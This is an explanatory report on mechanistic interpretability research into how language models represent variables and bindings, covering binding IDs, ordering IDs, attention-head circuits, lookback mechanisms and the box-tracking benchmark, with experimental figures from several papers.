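# How language models represent variables and constraints during multi-step problem solving

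## What it means for a model to represent a variable, and how this is tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each word, or piece of a word, is as the next one. A multi-step problem, such as a logic puzzle or a computer program, introduces several things, describes their properties and how these change, and ends with a question about one of them. The correct next word depends on all of this information. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a trained network runs. To study how models handle multi-step problems, they read the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer (its activations) and change some of them to find out which ones the answer depends on.

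Most of the difficulty fits into three short sentences:

> The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1. Box 1 contains the

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses longer texts of this kind, with seven boxes. In the two-box example, the model should continue with "peach" and "watch", in either order. To do this, a solver has to link the peach to Box 1 and not to Box 0, although the same sentence mentions both boxes. It also has to add the watch without losing the peach, and keep the contents of Box 0 unchanged. Only the last sentence shows which box the question is about, so a solver that prepares in advance has to prepare for both.

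In this report, an *entity* is a thing the text describes, such as Box 1, and an *attribute* is something the text says about it, such as that it contains the peach. A *binding* is the link a model keeps between the two. The *world state* is the set of facts that hold at a given point. For example, after the watch is put in Box 1, Box 0 holds the apple and Box 1 holds the peach and the watch. A *constraint* is a condition that a solution or a text must meet, such as a Sudoku rule, a rhyme or an instruction.

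A *variable* is a slot in a computation that can hold different values and that the computation uses in the same way whatever value it holds. The contents of Box 1 are a natural candidate. The second half of the definition matters more, because a network that had only memorised the sentence "Box 1 contains the peach" could produce the right word without having a variable for the contents of Box 1. It would fail if someone swapped the peach for a clock.

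### The binding problem

Cognitive scientists argued over whether neural networks can represent variables long before anyone asked the same about language models. If a network has one unit each for Ann, Pete, pie and jam, the texts "Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves jam and Pete loves pie" both switch on all four units. The network's activity is the same in both cases, so the information about who loves what is lost.

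In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a general version of this worry about neural network models of the mind. They argued that the only basic relation between units in a network is that one causes another to become more or less active, whereas expressions in a symbol system can also contain other expressions as parts. They compare two machines that infer A from "A&B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever something of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. P and Q are variables, so the rule works equally well for "C&D". In the network, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A", but no part of the first node means A. The labels are there for the human reader, and the network would run the same way with different ones.

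Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a symbol system, but only if the structure of the symbols causes the system's behaviour. A machine that contains structured expressions but runs without regard to their structure does not qualify. Current experiments on language models have to meet much the same requirement.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed a way for neural networks to bind variables to values. Most networks of the time handled structure with registers, a separate pool of units for each slot. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven such pools for seven letter positions. Smolensky thought registers were a poor fit for networks because they tie each variable to a fixed place. He instead represented each variable and its value as vectors (lists of numbers), multiplied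 every element of one by every element of the other, and added up the resulting tables for all the bindings.

A small example shows why this works. Let Ann be (1, 0), Pete (0, 1), pie (3, 1) and jam (2, 5). Adding the four vectors gives (6, 7) whoever loves what, so a plain sum loses the binding. The product of Ann and pie is a table with the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), and the product of Pete and jam has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 5). The sum of these tables has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), while if Ann loved jam and Pete loved pie, the rows would be (2, 5) and (3, 1). Multiplying the first sum by Ann's vector gives (3, 1), which is pie, the thing Ann loves. If Pete's vector were (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with Ann's, the same operation would return pie plus 0.6 times jam, and the two bindings would interfere. Smolensky showed that the parts of a structure can be recovered exactly if the structure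 is within the network's capacity, and that the representation degrades gradually beyond it.

Networks can therefore bind, but Smolensky built these bindings by hand, while a language model learns its bindings from training on text. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) study the problem empirically. Their opening example involves Ann, Pete, pie and jam, and they ask what a model that correctly answers "Who loves pie?" has stored, and where.

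### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds its result to them. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute the scores for the next token, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

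Within a layer, a feed-forward part works on each token separately, while *attention heads* move information between tokens. A head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* vector from the stream at each token. It compares the query at one token with the keys at that token and the earlier ones. Where the query matches a key well, the head copies much of the corresponding value into the stream at the querying token.

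Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. After the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan". In the simplest account, two attention heads produce this prediction. At the first "athan", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds the information "N came just before" to the residual stream. At the final "N", a head in a later layer produces a query for N, which matches the key at "athan". The value from that position then adds "athan" to the stream at the end of the text, where it becomes the prediction.

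An attention head in these models reads only from its own token and earlier ones. In the box example, the model processes "peach" before it reaches the words "Box 1", so the vector at "peach" cannot contain the box number. The number token is the first place where the model can link the peach to Box 1. Later sentences about putting, moving or removing objects cannot change the vector at "peach" either. If the model writes an updated list of what Box 1 contains, that list must therefore be at some later token. Otherwise, the model has to combine the separate pieces of information when the question arrives.

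### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. For the box example, they would run the model on many box texts, save the vector at the final "the" in some layer, and train the classifier to predict from that vector where the peach is. Tang and colleagues trained two sets of 100 probes, with one probe per object in each set. Probes in the first set chose among eight answers (one of the seven boxes, or nowhere), while probes in the second set decided only whether their object was in the box named in the question. If the eight-way probes succeed, the activations at that token encode where every object is. If only the yes-or-no probes succeed, the activations encode just which objects are in the named box. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so a probe that always answered "nowhere"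 would score well. Tang and colleagues therefore also computed a separate score for the objects that the text mentions.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information decoded, because the probe is a separate classifier and can pick up information that no later layer uses. In CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained on code, Tang and colleagues could decode that a text had removed an object from a box, both at the object's token and at the box number after it. Erasing this signal at the object's token brought the object back into the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number did not.

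*Patching*, also known as an *interchange intervention*, directly tests whether the model uses a representation. Researchers run the model on an original text and a counterfactual text, replace an activation in the original run with the corresponding activation from the counterfactual run, and let the remaining layers finish. It takes skill to choose a counterfactual text for which rival hypotheses predict different output words.

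Take the running example and add "the book is in Box 2" to the end of its first sentence. The question still asks about Box 1. For the counterfactual, use new objects in a new order: "The jar is in Box 2, the clock is in Box 1, the pin is in Box 0. Put the bell into Box 1. Box 2 contains the", where the right answer is "jar". Now copy the residual stream at the final "the", in some middle layer, from this run into the original one. What comes out depends on what the copied vector carried:

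| Content of the copied vector | Predicted next word in the original text |
|---|---|
| the answer itself | jar |
| the label of the box in question (Box 2) | book |
| the place of the relevant clause (first in the list) | apple |
| nothing that bears on the answer | peach or watch |

Suppose the model answers "apple". The word occurs nowhere in the counterfactual text, and it is a wrong answer to the original question. The natural explanation is that the vector held "first clause", and that later layers applied this to a list that was absent from the counterfactual run. This nearly meets the definition of a variable. The choice of layer also matters, since a vector from too early a layer may not yet carry anything relevant, and one from too late a layer may already carry the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues build their test pairs the same way.

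Patching a whole vector shows that information passes through a certain place, but not where it goes next. *Path patching* replaces the signal along a single route. *Interpretability in the Wild* first picks a sending head and a receiving component. It then runs the original text with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual run and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, and records what the receiver would then compute. In a last run on the original text, it inserts only this recorded result and measures how the model's output changes. Freezing the other heads prevents the sender's change from reaching the receiver through any of them.

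Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, applied the method to Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on texts with seven boxes and no changes to their contents. Their second text had random objects, box labels and question. For each route they computed the score (p′ − p)/p, where p is the probability of the correct word in the normal run and p′ its probability after patching. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5, and the most negative scores mark the routes that matter most. Starting from the output and working backwards, they found four groups of heads. Transferred to the question about the peach, the chain runs as follows:

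1. At the number in the first "Box 1", heads in one group collect information about the clause.
2. At the number in the question, a second group reads that information from the earlier mention of the same box.
3. At the final "the", a third group brings it to the end of the text.
4. Also at the final "the", a fourth group uses it to form queries that land on "peach", and copies the word from there.

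The chain thus carries information about where the last group should look, rather than the word "peach" itself. These components form a *circuit*, a set that is small compared with the model but able to do most of one task. This one had 72 heads after pruning. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, the circuit reached an accuracy of 0.66, the same as the full model, where guessing would give 0.14. Random sets of heads of the same size scored zero. This is strong evidence about which heads perform the task, but it concerns average accuracy, so the circuit and the full model may succeed on different texts. The experiment also kept all the feed-forward parts running, and it tested binding without any change of state.

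Simple explanations of attention heads can also be quite incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the two-head explanation of the "Nathan" pattern in a small two-layer model on ordinary web text. On their scale, 0 percent means the explanation does no better than assuming the later heads are irrelevant, and 100 percent means it reproduces the model's prediction error on every example. The simple explanation scored 28.2 percent, and a version that included more routes from the same tokens scored 48.6 percent.

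*Causal abstraction* formalizes the goal of all such experiments, which is to test whether a simple algorithm describes a network by checking that the same swap changes both in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task involving two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. For square, triangle, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also False. If the first variable's value is copied from the second input into the first, both variables indicate no match and the algorithm returns True, an answer that neither input gives by itself. A network that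 runs this algorithm must also switch to True when researchers make the same swap in the neurons that represent the first variable. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network that passes every such test.

For networks that come out of training, the match is seldom perfect, and a score takes the place of a yes or no:

*interchange intervention accuracy* = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tried)

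For the boxes, a candidate algorithm might be "find the place of the clause that names the box in question, then output the object in that place". For the example in the table, it predicts "apple". If researchers try 200 such pairs and the model outputs the word the algorithm predicts in 150, the accuracy is 0.75. Using different texts in each pair makes the test demanding, because a swap between identical texts would change nothing and the score would only compare the model's ordinary answers with the algorithm's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as an exact abstraction of the network at 100 percent accuracy and an approximate one below that. But the score applies only to the swaps that were tried, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which swaps to choose.

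In real models, a variable rarely has its own neurons. It may instead share neurons with other variables and correspond to one or a few directions in the space of activations. In that case, researchers rotate the coordinates of that space, swap only the part that belongs to the variable, and rotate back.

### The box benchmark

Kim and Schuster (2023) designed the box texts in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* to keep models from passing the test by shortcuts, which they had seen in earlier work. Li and colleagues (2021) had trained a probe on models that read about seven beakers of coloured liquid, and the probe recovered about 75 percent of the beakers' states. Kim and Schuster found that in 62.7 percent of the cases the beaker was still in its initial state, and many of the others were empty, which a model can infer from the word "drain" alone. In the 12.4 percent of cases that required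 combining the initial state with later changes, the probe was right 3.1 percent of the time.

Their own benchmark has seven boxes, 100 everyday objects and at most three objects in a box. A text describes the initial contents and then up to twelve operations, each of which puts an object into a box, removes one or moves one between boxes. Before the first operation and after each one, the model has to complete "Box N contains" for every box, which makes 91 questions for each of 2,200 scenarios. An answer counts only if it lists every object in the box and no others. No operation empties a box, since a model could ignore everything before such an operation. Harder versions include instructions to move "the contents" of a box without naming them, or refer to "the brain" when only the current state determines whether the big or the small one is meant.

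Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box being asked about. In the running example, no operation affects Box 0, so a model can answer a question about it by copying "apple" from the first sentence. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which reuses the benchmark, therefore separates such cases as trivial. One operation affects Box 1. Among the models that Kim and Schuster tested, GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a later model whose training included code, got the full contents right in more than a quarter of cases even after seven operations on a box.

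In Kim and Schuster's task, a model must report the contents of seven boxes, which few people could hold in mind. They argue that this is fair because a transformer can look back at any token, so it should be compared to a person who can reread the page after hearing the question. This is reasonable, but such a person could either keep a running list of the contents or wait for the question and then search the page. A high score is compatible with both methods, and Kim and Schuster acknowledge that behaviour alone doesn't show why a model succeeds.

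### Four views and where they part

Researchers have proposed four broad accounts of how models keep track of facts such as which box holds the peach. On one view, the vectors for Box 1 and the peach share an abstract marker, called a *binding ID*, that is unrelated to boxes or peaches, and the model finds the answer by matching markers. On another, models maintain a state, so that after "Put the watch into Box 1" some vector already reflects what each box now holds. A third view, which Tang and colleagues defend for the box task, is that models reconstruct the state only when the question makes clear which facts are relevant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models use several mechanisms side by side, and that how much each contributes depends on the context.

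Some of these views can be true together, because tags concern how a model links things and a maintained state concerns when it computes. Researchers still disagree about whether models update a state step by step and, if so, under what conditions. A related question about constraints is whether a model that must end a line on a rhyme represents the rhyme while writing the middle of the line or only on reaching the end.

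*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, reports that the number of layers limits how many steps a model can take without writing anything down. It also reports that a *chain of thought*, the reasoning steps a model writes out before its answer, can serve as an external memory. The apparent meaning of this text does not establish what it stores or whether the model relies on it. It is also unclear how far a mechanism found in one model on a task with seven boxes transfers to other tasks, models and kinds of training. The answers to all these questions depend on how much a probe or a patch can prove about a network whose internal workings nobody designed.

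## The view that models bind with abstract tags

On the tag view, a language model links two things without merging them by giving both the same tag. When it reads "Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam", it adds one tag to the vectors for Ann and pie and another to those for Pete and jam. To answer a question about Ann, the model looks for the other vector with Ann's tag. Like the number on a cloakroom ticket, a tag has nothing to do with the things it links, so the same tags can be reused for other pairs.

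If models bind with abstract tags, they have something close to variables, since the same tag works equally well for pie, jam and peaches. The view is also easy to test, because it predicts that moving a tag from one item to another will change the model's answer accordingly.

### The binding ID hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, made the idea precise and called the tags *binding IDs*. In their main task, the model is given a short text that places, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to output the city where Bob lives. This requires linking Bob to Thailand and recalling that its capital is Bangkok. They ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

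Number the pairs from 0, so that Alice and France form pair 0 and Bob and Thailand form pair 1. The hypothesis is that two *binding functions* determine everything about these tokens that matters for the answer:

- activations at an entity = Γ_E(entity, pair number)
- activations at an attribute = Γ_A(attribute, pair number)

On this view, the model answers a question about Bob by finding the attribute whose activations contain the same pair number as Bob's. This implies that the model uses no trace of Bob's name in the activations at "Thailand".

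Feng and Steinhardt derived two predictions from it, the first of which they call *factorizability*. Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan, and we copy the activations at "Italy" into the first text in place of those at "France", holding the activations at all other tokens fixed. The copied activations should contain Italy and the number 0, so the model should now place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. If the model instead stored the resident's name at the country, the copied activations would contain "Carol", and Alice would be left without a city. The results matched the tag hypothesis. When Feng and Steinhardt copied the first person and the first country together, the model gave the new city when asked about the new person, and assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates when asked about the old person.

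The second prediction is *position independence*. Without tags, a model could still match each name with the country that follows it most closely. The models in question apply position information inside each layer, when an attention head compares queries with keys, and don't add it to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore change a vector's apparent position in the text without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped. A model that matched by position should then have assigned Alice's city to Bob, but the answers hardly changed.

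The results for the two countries were slightly less clean, because a country that moved to a later position became more probable as an answer, whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each attribute's median score before they pick the model's top answer. The correction is fair, since a preference that doesn't depend on the question can't show which country the model has bound to which person. But their accuracies are for the corrected answers, which may be better than the model's raw ones.

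### Swapping two tags

The experiments so far move whole activations, content and tag together. To move a tag alone, one has to know how the two combine. Feng and Steinhardt guessed that the model adds them:

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_A(a) is a vector for the attribute and b_A(k) is a vector for the tag. Entities are represented the same way, with their own pair of vectors. Adding the vectors in each pair preserves the bindings because a transformer keeps each sum at its own token, whereas a single sum of all the vectors would lose them.

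Nobody can observe b_A(k) directly, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. The method is to average the vectors at the second country over many texts and subtract the same average for the first country. Because the countries vary from text to text, their contributions cancel out, which leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). In an invented example, the vector at "France" is (4, 1, 1) and the vector at "Thailand" is (2, 5, 3), where the first two numbers encode the country and the last one the tag. The tag difference is then (0, 0, 2). Adding it at "France" gives (4, 1, 3) and subtracting it at "Thailand" gives (2, 5, 1), which swaps the tags and leaves the countries unchanged.

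Feng and Steinhardt estimated the real differences from 500 samples and made this exchange for the countries, for the people, and for both at once. In the accuracies below, an answer is correct if it fits the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Tags afterwards | Predicted city for Alice | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Alice 0, Bob 1, France 0, Thailand 1 | Paris | 0.99 | 1.00 |
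| countries | Alice 0, Bob 1, France 1, Thailand 0 | Bangkok | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| people | Alice 1, Bob 0, France 0, Thailand 1 | Bangkok | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | Alice 1, Bob 0, France 1, Thailand 0 | Paris | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An accuracy near zero is much stronger evidence here than an accuracy of one half would be. The measure compares only the two cities, so a model whose binding was merely damaged would guess and be right about half the time. Instead, the model gave the other person's city almost every time. The last row is even stronger evidence, because two changes that each ruin the answer restore it when made together. Adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00.

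A model can also use edited tags in further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the text says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" before asking which colour Elizabeth likes. Accuracy for the two people was 0.73 and 0.79 with no exchange, between 0.24 and 0.28 after either exchange alone, and 0.71 and 0.77 after both exchanges. The method also worked almost perfectly on sentences that bind three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts".

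### How general the tags are

The tags in language models, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding IDs, are points in a continuous subspace rather than discrete labels, and any point can serve as a tag if it lies far enough from the others. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new tags, made by mixing, in various proportions, the differences between tags in texts with three pairs. When the two new tags were close together, the model could not tell the pairs apart and was right about half the time. When they were far apart, accuracy was high again, even for mixtures with negative proportions.

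Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the tags, because matching a query with a key naturally measures how close two vectors are. A later finding is consistent with this idea. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports that the order in which groups of entities appear is visible in the directions along which the query and key vectors vary most.

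Swapping tags worked in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, and it worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt take this as a counterexample to the common intuition that larger models are harder to interpret. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies the training conditions under which tags appear. It uses a stricter test, estimating the tag vectors from one half of the entities and trying them on the other half.

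If tags are independent of content, tags from one kind of text should work in another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts with three people and three countries and replaced them with differences between tags from other tasks. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| the capitals task itself | 0.88 |
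| the same facts, with all names before all countries | 0.87 |
| people and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| people and short biographies | 0.47 |
| none (tags left erased) | 0.30 |
| random vectors | 0.31 |

The result for shapes is the most impressive because those texts contain no people or places. The biographies did poorly as a source. An attribute in them is usually a whole sentence, so no single token could hold its tag.

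Feng and Steinhardt also found a task on which models bind without tags. They gave Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, a key such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then a film review, and asked for the right letter. They then swapped the two letters in a second text and copied its activations into the first, but only at the last piece of each option word ("ative" in "Negative") and the white space after it. This switched the answers almost completely. The tokens at those positions are identical in the two texts, and the tags should be too, because "Negative" comes first in both, so the copied activations must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. Models can therefore also bind by storing one item at the other's tokens, and experimenters can't assume that a given task uses tags without testing it.

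### Tags that encode order

The hypothesis numbers the pairs 0, 1, 2 for convenience, but any set of distinct marks would do. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the models' marks are ordered. They used seven-box texts that begin, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and end "Box Z contains the". From 1,000 such texts, they collected the vectors at the box letter in the question and computed the directions along which these vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the vectors for the boxes lined up along the first of these directions in the order the text introduced the boxes, regardless of their letters. Dai and colleagues call a box's place in this order its *ordering ID*.

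They then moved the vector at "Z" along the direction in equal steps. In the example above, the other five boxes hold a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat, in that order.

| Steps along the direction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the box in that place | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

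The model named the map twice and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each place in the order corresponds to a range of values, so a step of fixed size can land in the same range twice or jump over one. Averaged over many texts, the object in a given place gained most when the number of steps roughly matched the number of that place. The same direction exists in Llama 3, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models.

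Order of introduction usually correlates with token position, so Dai and colleagues had to separate the two. They put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the texts, which moves every box to a later position without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted dummy clauses so that the second box in one text and the third box in another had the same token position, and the values still corresponded to the boxes' order.

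This finding is consistent with position independence because Feng and Steinhardt moved vectors that already contained their tags. A model can use the order of the text when it writes a tag, and the tag then stays with the vector when researchers move it.

Another result from Dai and colleagues counts against the idea that the tag represents a binding. They rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes had nothing to do with each other, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The ordering IDs of an object and the box mentioned next to it were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, and the apparent binding tag may mark items mentioned at the same point in the text rather than items that belong together. A model that matched by this direction alone would link the apple to Box E, even though the text doesn't. In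 ordinary texts this would rarely cause an error, because a sentence that mentions a box and an object together usually relates them.

Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't explain how the model encodes order while it reads the list, because they studied only the vectors in the question. They add that they did not identify the components that write or read the ordering ID.

### The heads that use the order

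The 72-head circuit that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-7B supplies some of these components. Path patching had shown which heads feed which, but it doesn't reveal what information they pass on. To find out, they took a text with a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, followed by a question about Box X, and patched in the outputs of heads from other texts. One of these texts asked about the third of its own three boxes, so heads that carry the place of the clause should make the model answer "cross". Other texts tested in the same way for the object itself and for the label of the box. For each group of heads and each hypothesis, an optimisation procedure searched for the set of heads that together produced the predicted word. The results gave names to the four groups in the chain:

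- **Structure Readers**, the first group, responded to none of the three tests. Prakash and colleagues could name them only by what they attend to, which is mostly their own clause.
- **Position Detectors** are the heads at the box label in the question. 70 percent of them encode the place of the relevant clause.
- **Position Transmitters** pass this on to the last token, and 71 percent of them encode the same place.
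- **Value Fetchers**, which copy the answer, all encode the object itself. This was by far the largest group, with 50 of the 90 heads that path patching had selected before pruning.

The middle of the circuit thus carries a position in the list, which Dai and colleagues also found in the vectors in Llama 2. The two groups used different methods and looked at different parts of the network. Prakash and colleagues also have early evidence that the model counts this position from the start of the list of boxes, as an ordering ID would require, rather than from the start of the whole text.

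Prakash and colleagues wanted to explain an effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of texts. Goat and FLoat, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned only on arithmetic, reached an accuracy of 0.82 on the boxes, compared with 0.66 for the original. The fine-tuned models might have learned a new method or become better at using the old one. To investigate, the researchers took the 72 heads they had found in Llama-7B and ran only these in the fine-tuned models.

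| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations with users | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The original circuit accounts for most of the accuracy in all four models. In the arithmetic models, the circuit alone is more accurate than the full original Llama, though it doesn't explain all of their accuracy. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads that contain nearly all of the original heads, and the added heads have the same functions as the original ones.

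To find the step that had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same text and copied the outputs of one group of heads from Goat into Llama. Llama matched Goat's accuracy when it received the outputs of Goat's Value Fetchers. Copying the outputs of the Position Transmitters also improved accuracy considerably, and the results with FLoat were similar. Arithmetic training had therefore improved how the model encodes the position and the object without changing the method it uses. The success of this patching is remarkable because further training could have changed how the heads encode the information that passes between them. But this is one task in one small family of models, and Prakash and colleagues say that more cases are needed before anyone can call the pattern typical.

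The heads also don't fit the named groups neatly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), including four of the five people who described the circuit, had an AI system re-examine the same heads. It found several Value Fetchers whose behaviour does not consistently match the description. The team also swapped the weights of pairs of heads, because two heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads are easier to interchange within groups than between them. The published grouping scored 0.17 and random groupings −0.24. The published grouping therefore captures some real differences in function, but 0.17 is low enough that many heads could do several things or fit no group well.

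### Pointers and addresses in stories about beliefs

A list of boxes needs one tag per pair, but in a story the model may have to track who did what to which object, and also who knows about it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. According to the model's instructions, characters know only what they do or see themselves. The model should therefore answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

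The explanation they arrived at uses ordering IDs in a pattern they call a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of the same reference. One copy, the *address*, stays at an earlier token next to some useful information, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. When the pointer at the later token matches the address at the earlier one, an attention head fetches the payload. In terms of attention, the pointer supplies the query, the address the key and the payload the value. For the question about Carla's cup, there are two lookbacks in a row:

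1. While reading the story, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee the second.
2. At "coffee", it collects the IDs "second character" and "second object" as an address. The payload beside them is the ID "second drink".
3. When the question arrives, the model copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. They match the address at "coffee", and the model fetches "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
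4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer in its turn. It matches the ordering ID of "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

The pattern makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, because it processes the story before the question, and many different questions could follow. Storing an address with each item that may be needed takes less computation than answering every possible question in advance.

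Prakash and colleagues tested each link of this chain by patching Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model with 80 layers, on 80 pairs of stories per experiment. In the original story used to test the answer lookback, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the counterfactual story, Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contains the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". This is the wrong answer for both stories, but it is what a pointer to the first drink would produce in the original story, where beer is the first drink.

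The test of the binding lookback used a counterfactual story with the same two sentences in reverse order. It replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". This keeps the words the same, but the two words exchange addresses and payloads. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when the vectors were replaced in layers 33 to 38.

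The third experiment changes the ordering IDs at "Carla" and "cup", which are supposed to be the source of both the address and the pointer. This should have no effect on the answer, because the address and pointer change together and still match. But if the drink tokens are held fixed, the address keeps its old value while the pointer gets the new one, and the model should retrieve the wrong drink. Both predictions held, the second for changes in layers 20 to 34. If the model simply remembered that Carla's cup holds coffee, it would be hard to explain why the change affects the answer only when the drink tokens are held fixed.

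Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" to a story changes the right answer about Bob's belief from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from stories with this kind of sentence to find where the model stores this information. Patching the sentence itself worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between these ranges neither worked alone, but patching both places at once worked from layer 10 on. This is as expected if a third lookback takes place in the gap, since the pointer and address must match. Based on results from blocking attention to earlier sentences, Prakash and colleagues speculate that the payload of this lookback is the ordering ID of the observed character.

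They chose their models by performance, and many models could not do the task.

| Model | Accuracy without observation | Accuracy with observation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The patching results agreed across the first three models, although in the second and third Prakash and colleagues swapped only whole vectors and did not look for the subspaces. The experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly. The lookbacks therefore explain how strong models succeed, but the work doesn't address what goes wrong in weak ones.

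Prakash and colleagues also ran a few of their experiments on BigToM, a set of more natural stories by other researchers. The pointer appeared in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the ranges for their own stories. But the subspaces that hold the pointer differed significantly between the two sets, which is in some tension with the finding that tags transfer from shapes to capitals. Models may well use a general method but encode the tags differently depending on the kind of text.

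### Longer texts and more kinds of tags

Nearly all of this evidence comes from very short texts. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, and the stories about Bob and Carla have two characters, two objects and two drinks. Prakash and colleagues also tried three of each. The three strong models could still answer when no character observes another, and patching one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same lookbacks. None of the three could consistently solve the version in which one character observes another. The lists of seven boxes are longer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that earlier studies of retrieval by position either tested it in narrow settings or predicted the models' behaviour poorly. They find that such retrieval becomes unreliable in long lists.

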